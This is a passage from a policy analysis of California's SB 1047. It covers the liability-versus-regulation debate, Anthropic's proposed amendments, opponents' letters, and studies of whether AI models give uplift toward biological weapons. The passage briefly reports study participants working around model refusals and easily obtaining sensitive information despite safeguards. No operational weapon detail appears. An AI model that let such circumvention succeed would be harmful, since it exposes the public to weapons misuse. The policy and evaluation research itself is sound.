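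SB 1047 and the criminal statutes aim to prevent some of the same harm, but they bind different people at different times. The bill placed its main duties on the developer before the model's release, and so before a person seeking a weapon could start using it.

Andreessen Horowitz weakened the claim of duplication later in the same letter, when it complained that the bill's remedies went "well beyond existing tort law". It argued that existing law limits liability because courts often bar negligence claims for purely financial loss where a contract governs the relationship. The firm could answer that the bill repeated old prohibitions and merely added new burdens, but the bill was intended to add those burdens. The contract rule would also rarely matter after a biological attack, because the victims would be suing over deaths and injuries, and most would have no contract with the developer.

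Congress has also restricted who may possess certain biological agents, rather than only punishing their misuse. In the 2013 edition of the U.S. Code, the neighbouring section 175b makes it a crime to possess certain listed agents without registering. A supplier who transfers such an agent to someone they know "or has reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered faces up to five years in prison. A supplier can therefore commit a crime without intending harm, by ignoring signs that the recipient is unregistered.

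This is the closest equivalent in the weapons statutes to the duty SB 1047 would have put on developers, but a supplier hands over the dangerous material itself, while a model provides information or advice that may or may not be useful. Congress also attached a note to its 1989 act on biological weapons saying it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research or development. Opponents of SB 1047 could reasonably cite this as a precedent for regulating dangerous materials and leaving research alone.

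Criminal law does not obviously cover critical harm done by a model acting largely on its own. There may be no one to convict if no person intended the act or knew of it.

### When punishment comes too late

The remaining question is whether the threat of later punishment or damages is enough to make people careful beforehand. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules set in advance. He thought the choice between them depended on who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue that party, and what each system costs to run.

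Shavell was writing about accidents and damages, but his reasoning largely applies to attackers too. Someone with $20,000 who does $10 billion of harm can lose only $20,000 in court. Prison is a much heavier threat, but it does little to deter an attacker who expects to escape and nothing to deter one who expects to die. Some attackers will also think their cause is worth a life sentence. If punishment won't deter these people, the law has to stop them physically or give someone else a reason to obstruct them.

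The developer is one candidate, and Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, provides a way to work out how careful the threat of a lawsuit would make it. A party spends an amount *x* on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability *p(x)* of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the party chooses the *x* that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

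*x + p(x) × h*

The party itself considers only what it will have to pay. If the chance of a lawsuit after an accident is *q*, and the party's assets are *y*, it minimises a different sum:

*x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*

Here *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the party's assets. If a lawsuit is not certain, or the harm exceeds the assets, the party spends too little on care.

In an example with invented figures, a developer has $1 billion in assets and a model that could enable an attack causing $50 billion in harm. If victims had a 50 percent chance of suing successfully after an attack, the developer would expect to pay $500 million, or 1 percent of the harm. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would cut the yearly chance of an attack from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The safeguard would be worth $50 million a year to society (a thousandth of $50 billion) but would save the developer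 only $500,000 (a thousandth of $500 million), so a developer that weighed only the money would not buy it.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm however careful it was. Negligence law gives the developer a stronger incentive, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If reasonable care means buying the safeguard, doing so eliminates the developer's expected liability of $1.5 million a year (3 in 1,000 times $500 million), which is still well below the safeguard's $5 million cost. The incentive also stops growing once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, so the result would be the same for an attack that caused $500 billion in harm.

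A richer company would have more to lose. Google or Meta could cover the damages from a $500 million cyberattack many times over, so the threat of a lawsuit might work fairly well for harms of that size. It would work least well for a start-up whose model contributed to a pandemic. The formula also leaves out a company's reputation and its staff's consciences, both of which may matter more than damages.

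Shavell did not conclude that rules are always better than lawsuits. In his own example, parties could each do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. They knew their own risk, but the regulator knew only the range. The best single rule, used alone, required everyone to spend $86.12 on care. He compared this rule with liability in three cases:

| Party's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best required spending if both are used |
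|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

Liability did better than a uniform rule in the first two cases because the rule made the safest parties spend too much and let the most dangerous spend too little. It did worse in the third, where a party capable of causing $100,000 of harm expected to pay only $30,000. Even that party expected to pay 30 percent of the harm, compared with 1 percent for the hypothetical developer.

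In the first two cases, using both tools was better than using either alone. The rule set a minimum, and fear of lawsuits led the riskier parties to exceed it, so the rule could be more lenient. Shavell stressed in the published version of the paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), that using both is generally best for society. This is a reason not to treat SB 1047 as redundant merely because other law covers the same harm, but it does not show that the bill set the right minimum.

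Shavell's case for rules also depends on what the regulator knows. He thought a public authority was at less of a disadvantage, and might even be better informed, when judging a risk took special technical expertise. For AI and biological weapons, the risk a particular model poses depends on both the model and the weapons and people involved. Developers know their models best, while governments probably know more about weapons and the people who want them.

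### The risk of getting the rules wrong

Opponents had good reasons to distrust rules written in 2024 for models that did not yet exist. Andreessen Horowitz recalled that in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "supercomputers" using a measure of computing speed that an ordinary smartphone would now exceed. SB 1047's thresholds could have become just as outdated. Starting in 2027, the state could raise the operation counts but also lower them, and the firm objected that the July text gave officials no real guidance on when to do either.

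Andreessen Horowitz warned that hackers could exploit a built-in shutdown mechanism, and compared requiring one to putting a back door in encrypted software. This objection is more serious than the complaint about cost, because the rule might increase the risk it was meant to reduce. How serious it is in practice depends on the design. A company that runs a model on its own servers can already turn them off, and protecting that ability from outsiders is an ordinary security problem.

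The firm also expected the certificates of risk in the July text to become less informative over time, because lawyers would tell start-ups to list every conceivable danger in case an omission led to prosecution. Andreessen Horowitz cited research on company disclosures to investors, which found that beyond a certain volume, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. The August amendments removed the threat of perjury, which was the strongest reason to over-report, but a cautious lawyer would probably still have preferred a long list.

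Rules cost money even if nothing goes wrong. Shavell (2012) argued that negligence law has an advantage here because a court examines conduct only after harm occurs, while a regulator has to check compliance whether or not it does. SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to pay for an annual audit. Andreessen Horowitz added that even well-funded start-ups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers, so the same paperwork would burden them more than it would Google. That burden would have fallen only on start-ups that trained or extensively modified a covered model, but those were the companies most likely to compete with the largest ones.

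The complaint about vagueness is harder to defend. In the July text, the only explanation of "reasonable assurance" was that it did not mean full or practical certainty. Courts have long applied its replacement, "reasonable care", though not to frontier models. But the existing law that Andreessen Horowitz preferred includes negligence, which is equally imprecise. Critics also seldom acknowledged the trade-off between precision and adaptability. A precise rule, such as a fixed list of tests, makes companies' duties clear but may soon be out of date, while a general standard can adapt to new models only by leaving companies unsure what it requires.

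### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried to keep the duty on developers while avoiding most of these problems. It set out its proposal on 23 July in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if lawmakers accepted all of its amendments. It said it might or might not support the bill if they accepted only some.

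It wanted the law to rely mainly on deterrence. A company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or follow its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the plan would be evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else was partly responsible.

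Anthropic argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, courts should not blame the laptop's manufacturer, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. But a developer can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help with destruction. In Anthropic's view, the developer therefore has a duty to investigate how others might use the model to cause a catastrophe, and to take sensible precautions. The comparison is an argument against holding only the wrongdoer responsible, but it is less persuasive for open-weight models, whose users can remove the refusals.

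Anthropic also argued from its own experience that detailed rules would be premature. Its leaders had spent months drafting its safety policy, yet they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Training a large model can take months, the company added, so developers can't realistically describe every later test in reproducible detail before they begin. It feared that officials would "simply be wrong" about what prevents catastrophes. These reports are useful because Anthropic had tried to do what the bill demanded, but the company also had an interest in the outcome. It already had a safety policy, and a law that compared companies' policies after a disaster would have favoured those that had invested in one early.

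Anthropic also thought deterrence should appeal to honest sceptics of catastrophic risk, who could decline to guard against dangers they did not believe in "at their own peril". Shavell's analysis suggests that this is the weakest part of the proposal. In an extension of his model, parties who underestimate a risk that the regulator understands take even less care than their limited assets would lead them to, which strengthens the case for a rule in advance. Sceptical developers would be in that position if they turned out to be wrong. They could pay for damage only until they went bankrupt, and the public would bear the remaining losses.

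Lawmakers accepted part of Anthropic's proposal in August. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on August 16 that Wiener said the amendments took the company's concerns into account. The final bill made the quality of a developer's plan a factor in judging whether the developer had taken reasonable care, dropped the separate regulator, and limited the penalties that could be imposed before any harm occurred. It kept the mandatory audits. It also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days, and the rules for computing clusters, which Anthropic had wanted to delete.

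In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and its own version. It now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. It valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, since nothing at the time stopped them from making misleading statements about their tests. It also thought the bill clarified existing tort law, so that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse. Anthropic still worried about overreach, especially through court orders and state rules for auditors.

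In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that the safety plans under SB 1047 were flexible and that their details were up to the companies. It described the bill more harshly when it later endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next bill on frontier AI. It praised the new bill's disclosure requirements and contrasted them with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts".

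## The claim that AI models add little to weapons risk

Anthropic wanted a lighter duty on developers than SB 1047 imposed. Any such duty is worthwhile only if AI models make mass-casualty weapons noticeably easier to build or use, and many opponents of the bill doubted that they did.

### "Entirely theoretical"

Eight groups made the claim most bluntly in a joint letter asking Newsom for a veto. NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, published the letter, and the other signatories included R Street, Chamber of Progress and TechFreedom. They called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical". They argued that nobody had yet misused a foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose AI model, to cause mass casualties, and that recent academic research had concluded that language models "cannot learn independently or acquire new skills" and therefore posed no existential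 threat.

Research on whether a model can teach itself more is irrelevant to weapons risk, because someone who wants a weapon only needs a model that can already provide useful information. The bill also applied to harms far smaller than a threat to humanity's survival.

The lack of real cases is weak evidence, because such attacks are very rare anyway. If, to use invented figures, the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack were 1 percent without AI and 2 percent with it, the chance of two years passing without an attack would be 98 percent without AI and 96 percent with it. An observer who saw two years without an attack would therefore learn almost nothing about whether AI had doubled the risk.

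Representative Lofgren was more careful in her letter of 7 August, which House Science Committee Democrats published. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models led to mass casualties or the creation of weapons, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also objected that the science of testing models was too immature to support the bill's requirements. She supported regulation against "demonstrable risks to public safety" and asked the legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

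Lofgren said that nobody had shown the risk to be high, not that it was low, and she thought a legislature should wait until somebody had. In support, her footnotes cite an academic paper and a federal report, both mainly about open-weight models.

### How to measure marginal risk

The paper was by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of its 25 authors worked at universities, and a few worked at Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Mozilla's AI company, which build or promote open models. They wanted to explain why researchers who looked at the same models disagreed so sharply about the danger. One group might observe that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens, and another that the same information is on the internet. Both can be right, so the authors proposed to measure the difference a model makes,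 in six steps:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the attackers, their resources and what they would do with the model. A lone amateur and a state laboratory need different kinds of help.
2. Estimate the existing risk, which is how serious the threat would be if no open model existed.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal. For phishing these include email filters, and for weapons they include criminal law.
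4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing. A model adds risk if it makes a new kind of harm possible, or so much of an old kind that the defences cannot cope.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, either with new defences or by improving old ones. AI may help here too.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

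Kapoor and colleagues then checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had not completed all the steps. The study on biological weapons had left out four of them, including those on existing risk and evidence of marginal risk. They concluded that research was "insufficient" to establish the marginal risk of open models for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons. They added that an incomplete study was not necessarily flawed, but that it could not by itself show that open models had increased the risk.

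Lofgren's sentence is a fair summary of that finding, provided it isn't read as a finding that the models are safe. The paper's position on policy was also close to hers. It recommended that governments first fund independent research, then intervene if that research showed a significant marginal risk, for instance by strengthening downstream defences. It also said that heavy duties on open developers needed a strong justification.

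But they acknowledged that their method has limits. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it cannot be used by itself to decide whether a company should release a model. It also covers only known kinds of risk, which matters for SB 1047 because the bill's drafters were partly worried about threats that did not exist yet.

### The federal report

Lofgren's other source was *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report that President Biden had ordered from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. She correctly described its main recommendation, that the government should monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. NTIA took this position because it found the evidence insufficient to establish either that restrictions were warranted or that they never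 would be.

She did not mention that NTIA also wanted the government to collect better evidence by encouraging standards and, "if appropriate", compelling audits and disclosures from developers of powerful models, whether open or closed. SB 1047's annual audits and published safety protocols were roughly similar measures at the state level. Someone who accepted all of NTIA's advice could have opposed the bill's ban on risky releases and still supported its transparency rules.

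NTIA also defined marginal risk narrowly, counting only the risk that open weights add beyond closed models, other technologies and the open models already in circulation. If a closed model and an open one would help a terrorist equally, the open model's marginal risk is zero by this definition, though both are dangerous. NTIA acknowledged this problem, writing that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one. The definition suited Biden's question, which was about open weights. SB 1047 covered closed models too, so its critics needed to compare the world with these models to the world without them.

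The report is less consistent on weapons than on policy. In the chapter *Public Safety*, NTIA wrote that it "remains unclear" how the weapons-related information from open models compares with what people can find elsewhere. A few paragraphs later, it stated that no current model, open or closed, offered any "uplift" (improvement in what a person can do with a model's help) over the internet. The only note to that statement, which appears in the agency's web version of the chapter, gives a possible counterexample, Google's AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

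NTIA was also concerned that specialised tools for designing biological molecules might produce new information, whereas language models mostly pass on existing information. SB 1047 would probably have missed most of these tools, since few cost anywhere near $100 million to train. This was a weakness in the supporters' own case, because the bill's thresholds depended on a model's size rather than its usefulness for weapons.

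The agency's most important warning was that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was out, because researchers mostly study models that companies have already released. That delay may be tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw, but an open-weight model can't be withdrawn. Waiting for proof is therefore riskiest for open-weight models, the ones Lofgren most wanted to protect.

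### The experiments of January 2024

A lack of evidence suggests that the risk is low if researchers have looked hard enough that they would have found a high one. Researchers had run two experiments to look for the risk by the time Wiener introduced his bill, and Kapoor and colleagues cited both.

RAND, an American research institute, ran the first study. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), researchers played attackers and wrote plans for a biological attack. Twelve teams of three people worked on four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams each had the internet plus one of two language models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

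Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan for biological and operational feasibility on a scale from 1 to 9. RAND combined the two scores using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan that scored 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, not the ordinary average of 5. The lower result makes sense because an attack fails if either part fails.

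Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. According to a second-hand account by AI CERTs, a certification company, the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. DailyAI, a news site, reported that no team produced a workable plan.

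RAND's researchers acknowledged that such a small experiment could detect little. Only four teams worked without a model, and the researchers thought the teams' differing skills probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. They also did not measure how far the models were from being useful. RAND ran three extra teams with different backgrounds, and AI CERTs reported that one of them wrote the best plan in the experiment. Its members were highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. One team's result is very weak evidence, but it is a reason to test skilled users separately.

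OpenAI published the second experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), six days later. Of its 100 participants, half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants answered written questions on five stages of making and using a biological weapon, and outside experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

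| Gain from GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant, partly because OpenAI applied a stricter threshold to account for making many comparisons, some of which can look significant by chance. In a footnote, it acknowledged that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It also warned that ordinary significance tests guard against false alarms, but that missing a real danger may be much worse. It concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" and may have made it easier for experts to get information about biological threats.

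The students' smaller gain may reflect GPT-4's safeguards as much as its knowledge. The experts used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

These experiments support a modest version of the opponents' premise, that the language models of 2023 did not make a large difference to planning an attack on paper. OpenAI also noted that bioterrorism was rare even though dangerous information was surprisingly easy to find online. It inferred that the main obstacles were probably access to a laboratory and expertise in using one. Kapoor and colleagues also thought that information might not be the major barrier. This is the opponents' best argument, but it is stronger for laboratory access than for expertise, since people might learn the expertise from a good enough model.

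The experiments do not support the word "theoretical". They were too small to rule out a moderate effect, and they tested only biology, so they provide no evidence about chemical or nuclear weapons. The models they tested were also probably too small to be covered by SB 1047, which was aimed at the next generation. According to DailyAI, Mouton himself said that the failure of 2023's models did not mean later ones could not succeed.

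### Wiener's reply to Lofgren

Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He wrote that the bill addressed "very tangible risks" such as new pathogens and attacks on the electric grid, which Biden's executive order on AI also covered, and not "Terminator" scenarios. He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had named weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models. He quoted an expert who had tested one model intensively and thought such tools had gone from "absolute crap a year ago to being quite good". He also quoted Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, who expected advanced models to be able to create novel pathogens soon.

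Most of this is expert opinion about a trend. Wiener overstated it by calling it "substantial evidence", and he mentioned neither RAND's experiment nor OpenAI's. Testimony that a model has become good at answering questions also lacks the comparison with the internet that Kapoor and colleagues had asked for. But a trend was more relevant to a bill about future models than a single measurement of GPT-4, and Lofgren's letter did not address the trend.

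Wiener was more persuasive on two other points. Lofgren had complained that the bill ignored existing harms, and Wiener listed nine other bills before the legislature on deepfakes, discrimination, election advertising and similar subjects. He explained that California usually passes separate bills for separate problems, while Congress often combines them. Lofgren had also objected that testing was immature. Wiener replied that NIST, the federal standards agency, had just issued draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, and he argued that a legislature that waits for complete standards will never legislate. The draft showed that standards were coming, but it did not remove Lofgren's objection, because a company could have followed it and still not known whether a court would be satisfied.

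Lofgren and Wiener disagreed less about the facts than about who should carry the burden of proof. Lofgren wanted evidence of danger before the state imposed duties, while Wiener wanted developers to look for that evidence, since they had the models and had already promised to test them. "Further study" of an unreleased model requires the cooperation of the company building it, so Lofgren's approach relied on companies keeping voluntary promises.

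### The exclusion for public information

SB 1047 addressed the claim that models only repeat what is already on the internet. The final text excluded from "critical harm" any harm that a model caused or enabled by giving out information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. It also excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

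The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains that the first clause means the bill "only includes marginal risks". It interprets the second as often depending on whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer. Both clauses are therefore tests of marginal risk. If the opponents' premise was true of a particular model, the developer could have released that model without breaking the bill's ban on unreasonable risk. The developer would still have had to pay for the testing, the protocol and the audits, so the premise supported objections to the bill's cost but gave little support to the claim that it would block harmless models.

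The bill's baseline was cleverer than critics acknowledged. It did not count other covered models as public sources, so a company could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous one. This avoided the problem with NTIA's definition. But the bill did count cheaper models below the threshold. As those improved, they would have made more information "publicly accessible", and the bill would have treated a harm as critical only if one of the largest models had provided something beyond that information.

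The phrase "ordinary person" caused a dispute. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, noted that a developer could still be liable for public information if an ordinary person could not access it. That is correct, but the test was about access, not understanding, so a scientific paper that anyone can download is accessible even to an ordinary person who cannot understand it.

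The bill's text does not settle the harder question of what counts as "information". A model might help an attacker mainly by explaining, correcting mistakes and selecting what mattered from thousands of pages, much as a tutor can get a student through an exam using only what is in the textbook. Each fact might then be public even though the help was not. A developer would have argued that the exclusion for public information applied, and the Attorney General would have disagreed.

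The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) narrowed the gap a year later. Its equivalent clause excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. Scattered facts are arguably not similar in form to an organised explanation. The new clause also drops the reference to an ordinary person and no longer counts smaller foundation models as public sources, which makes the exclusion harder for a developer to use.

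### The evidence since 2024

Later tests have separated knowing how to do laboratory work from being able to do it, which people often conflated in the 2024 debate.

AI models have become much better at supplying expert knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a 2025 examination in practical virology, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the human experts. A written test like this shows that a model has expert knowledge, but not that an untrained person could get that knowledge from the model, recognise errors in it, or apply it in a laboratory.

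*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* addresses the first of those doubts, using work done on computers, not in a laboratory. Novices were given problems from eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87). Scores from experts using the internet were available for four of the sets, and the novices with AI models beat the experts on three.

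NTIA's statement that no model offered uplift over the internet is therefore out of date, at least for tasks on a computer. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help available. And 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. That figure is self-reported, but it is a bad sign for any policy that relies on refusals alone.

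In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI began to act on the possibility of serious uplift. Each released a model with stronger protections against biological misuse, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in May and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July. Both described this as a precaution. Neither had shown that its model would enable a novice to make a weapon, but neither was confident enough to rule it out. These decisions show that two companies with a commercial interest in calling the risk theoretical had stopped doing so, though such decisions don't measure the risk itself.

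The best evidence on physical work favours the sceptics. A pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), defined "real uplift" as raising an untrained person's skills until they can competently carry out a complex technical task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested something close to this on a larger scale. Researchers had previously run only a few laboratory studies, most of them very small or short. Hong and co-authors randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They registered their analysis plan before they knew which results belonged to which group, and independent judges assessed the work.

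On the main measure, 5.2 percent of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it. Access to expert-level answers did not make beginners competent at laboratory work. This is the strongest evidence so far for the view of the bill's opponents that the hard part of making a weapon is physical, and it is much better than the evidence they had in 2024.

If the trial's two groups were about equal in size, the percentages amount to roughly four successes against five. With numbers that low, even a doubling of the success rate would probably not have reached statistical significance, so the trial rules out a dramatic effect on novices but not a moderate one. It also tested beginners, who had the most to learn about basic technique, so it provides little evidence about trained scientists or organised groups. Developers have released much stronger models since the mid-2025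 ones used in the trial, and no public laboratory trial appears to have tested those with novices.

Anthropic assessed a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, in its June 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of that model and Claude Fable 5. The company judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources. It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders cannot fully check the company's verdict on its own product, but it is compatible with the laboratory trial, because a well-resourced group can hire people with the practical skills that the novices lacked. A developer that had reached such a verdict would also have found it hard to argue, under SB 1047's exclusion, that its model only repeated what an ordinary person could find online.

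## The physical controls that opponents proposed in 2024

If beginners fail mainly at laboratory work, controlling the materials and equipment for that work is an obvious alternative to regulating models. Few of SB 1047's opponents proposed it in 2024. The clearest proposal came in a letter of 19 August from two Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California State Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that, to address the risk of AI models creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the country should focus on "federal rules to control physical tools" needed to make them.

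### The letters of 15 and 19 August

Lofgren and Eshoo told Rivas that they had described this approach in a letter to Newsom four days earlier. Six other California Democrats signed that letter with them: Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa.

Journalists who covered the earlier letter focused on its other arguments. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* quoted the members as saying that safety methods were immature and that the bill neglected deepfakes, points Lofgren had already made to Wiener. A San Francisco Chronicle story, reprinted as Government Technology's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, reported much the same. Neither article mentions physical controls.

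Lofgren and Eshoo named no particular tool, bill or agency in their letter to Rivas. "Physical tools" could mean machines that make DNA, equipment for producing nerve agents or centrifuges that enrich uranium, and each would need different rules. They wrote that "robust controls" already existed for many of the physical threats and that Congress and federal agencies were considering more, but they did not say which threats lacked such controls. If physical controls are to replace a duty on developers, those gaps are the most important detail, because an attacker will look for the material that nobody checks.

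The proposal has an advantage over SB 1047 because its value does not depend on how dangerous AI models are. Checking who buys dangerous materials is useful even against an attacker who learned everything from a textbook. Lofgren and Eshoo thought there was too little evidence to justify restricting models, but a legislature could adopt such checks without first settling the argument about marginal risk.

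The main limitation of the physical controls is that they leave out some of the harms in the bill, namely cyberattacks and crimes by largely autonomous models. Someone who attacks a power grid through its software needs no pathogen or uranium, so controls on laboratory supplies would not hinder the attack. Lofgren and Eshoo proposed physical controls only against weapons of mass destruction, so even complete controls would have left the other harms to existing law.

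Lofgren and Eshoo also supported the bill's whistleblower protections and called its new public reporting requirements a "positive change" that would make the risks of frontier systems more visible. Those requirements apply to the companies that build models, however the models are later used. The two members therefore objected to particular kinds of model-level regulation, chiefly liability and limits on open releases.

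### What the other opponents offered

Wiener complained on 1 July that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had given him no realistic alternative. Andreessen Horowitz's letter a month later cited federal criminal statutes but named no physical control, and most other opponents were no more specific. The table compares the main documents, relying on reports by journalists and commentators for the letters from Y Combinator, Meta and OpenAI.

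| Document (2024) | Alternative offered | Physical control | Law or enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator founders' letter, June | Hold people who abuse the tools responsible | None reported | None reported |
| Meta's letter, June | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Coalition letter, June | Change the bill substantially or withdraw it | None | None |
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Penalise bad conduct | None | Three existing criminal statutes |
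| Engine, 6 August | Regulate problematic outputs or high-risk applications | None | None for weapons |
| Lofgren, 7 August | Study the subject further | None | None |
| Lofgren and Eshoo, 19 August | Federal rules on physical tools | A general category | No bill or agency |
| OpenAI, August | Regulate frontier models federally | None reported | Three federal bills |
| Joint veto letter, August | Use other state bills against bad actors | None | Other state bills |

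R Street Institute's June *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* shows that some opponents felt little need to propose anything. Its signatories objected that the bill was out of step with the approach suggested by a bipartisan working group on AI in the US Senate, and offered to help find "a path forward" without describing one.

Engine (2024), an advocacy group for start-ups, argued that any threshold based on computing power would quickly become outdated, and that regulating problematic outputs or high-risk applications would be more "timeless". For weapons, this has the same weakness as Andrew Ng's proposal to regulate applications, because lawmakers would still have to decide who must prevent dangerous outputs. The only alternative bill Engine named was SB 893, for a public AI research hub.

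Red teaming is the only measure Ng supported that has much to do with weapons, and it tests the model itself. Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun focused on the damage they expected from the bill.

In a four-page letter, OpenAI wrote that rules for frontier models should be "shaped and implemented at the federal level" because of their importance to national security and competitiveness. It also said it supported three bills in Congress. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a LessWrong post by a supporter of SB 1047 that describes the letter, calls those bills reasonable to support but says none of them could replace SB 1047. It also complains that OpenAI had not identified any provision it considered harmful. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, publicly asked the company to list the rules it would accept if its competitors had to obey them too.

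A preference for federal law is reasonable, but it concerns who should regulate and leaves open whether they should control models or materials. OpenAI's letter therefore gives little support to the case for physical controls, even though it also opposed SB 1047. The company backed AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content, so it did not object to all state regulation of AI. It could consistently argue that weapons are a national matter and labels are not, although the post's author thought AB 3211 would also have imposed its rules far beyond California.

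The trade associations that asked for a veto after the final votes objected mainly to the burden. SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, warned on 30 August of damage to innovation, the state's economy and national security. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) said on 6 September that efforts to promote AI safety were "critical", but called the bill's "know your customer" requirements for computing clusters intrusive and "industry-killing".

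Synthesis screening also involves checking customers, so physical controls would have put a similar burden on different companies, mostly outside the AI industry. Those companies may be the right ones to bear it, since a DNA manufacturer can see what a customer is ordering. AI companies and their investors would have borne little of that burden, so it is surprising that so few of them recommended physical controls.

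### The state bills against bad actors

In the joint veto letter published by NetChoice (2024), eight groups claimed that California's legislature was already advancing bills against people who misuse AI. The legislature was indeed considering many AI bills that year, including the nine on deepfakes, discrimination and similar subjects that Wiener had listed for Lofgren. Roll Call quoted Tony Samp, head of AI policy at the law firm DLA Piper, as saying that Newsom signed 17 AI-related measures, on concerns "like deepfakes, data transparency, and labeling".

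None of these subjects is a weapon. A ban on sexual deepfakes punishes misuse, which supports the groups' general principle that legislators can target harmful conduct. But it would do nothing to stop someone from acquiring a pathogen, so the joint letter's claim does not address the part of SB 1047 that dealt with mass casualties.

The groups also had a better answer available in the members' letter of 15 August, which they quoted on the impossibility of controlling users. Lofgren and Eshoo said that the letter had also proposed controls on physical tools, but the groups didn't repeat that proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren's letter of 7 August and a statement by Khanna in its request for a veto. The members' authority helped the opposition, but their proposal for physical controls seems to have spread much less than their criticism of the bill.

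### What Congress had before it

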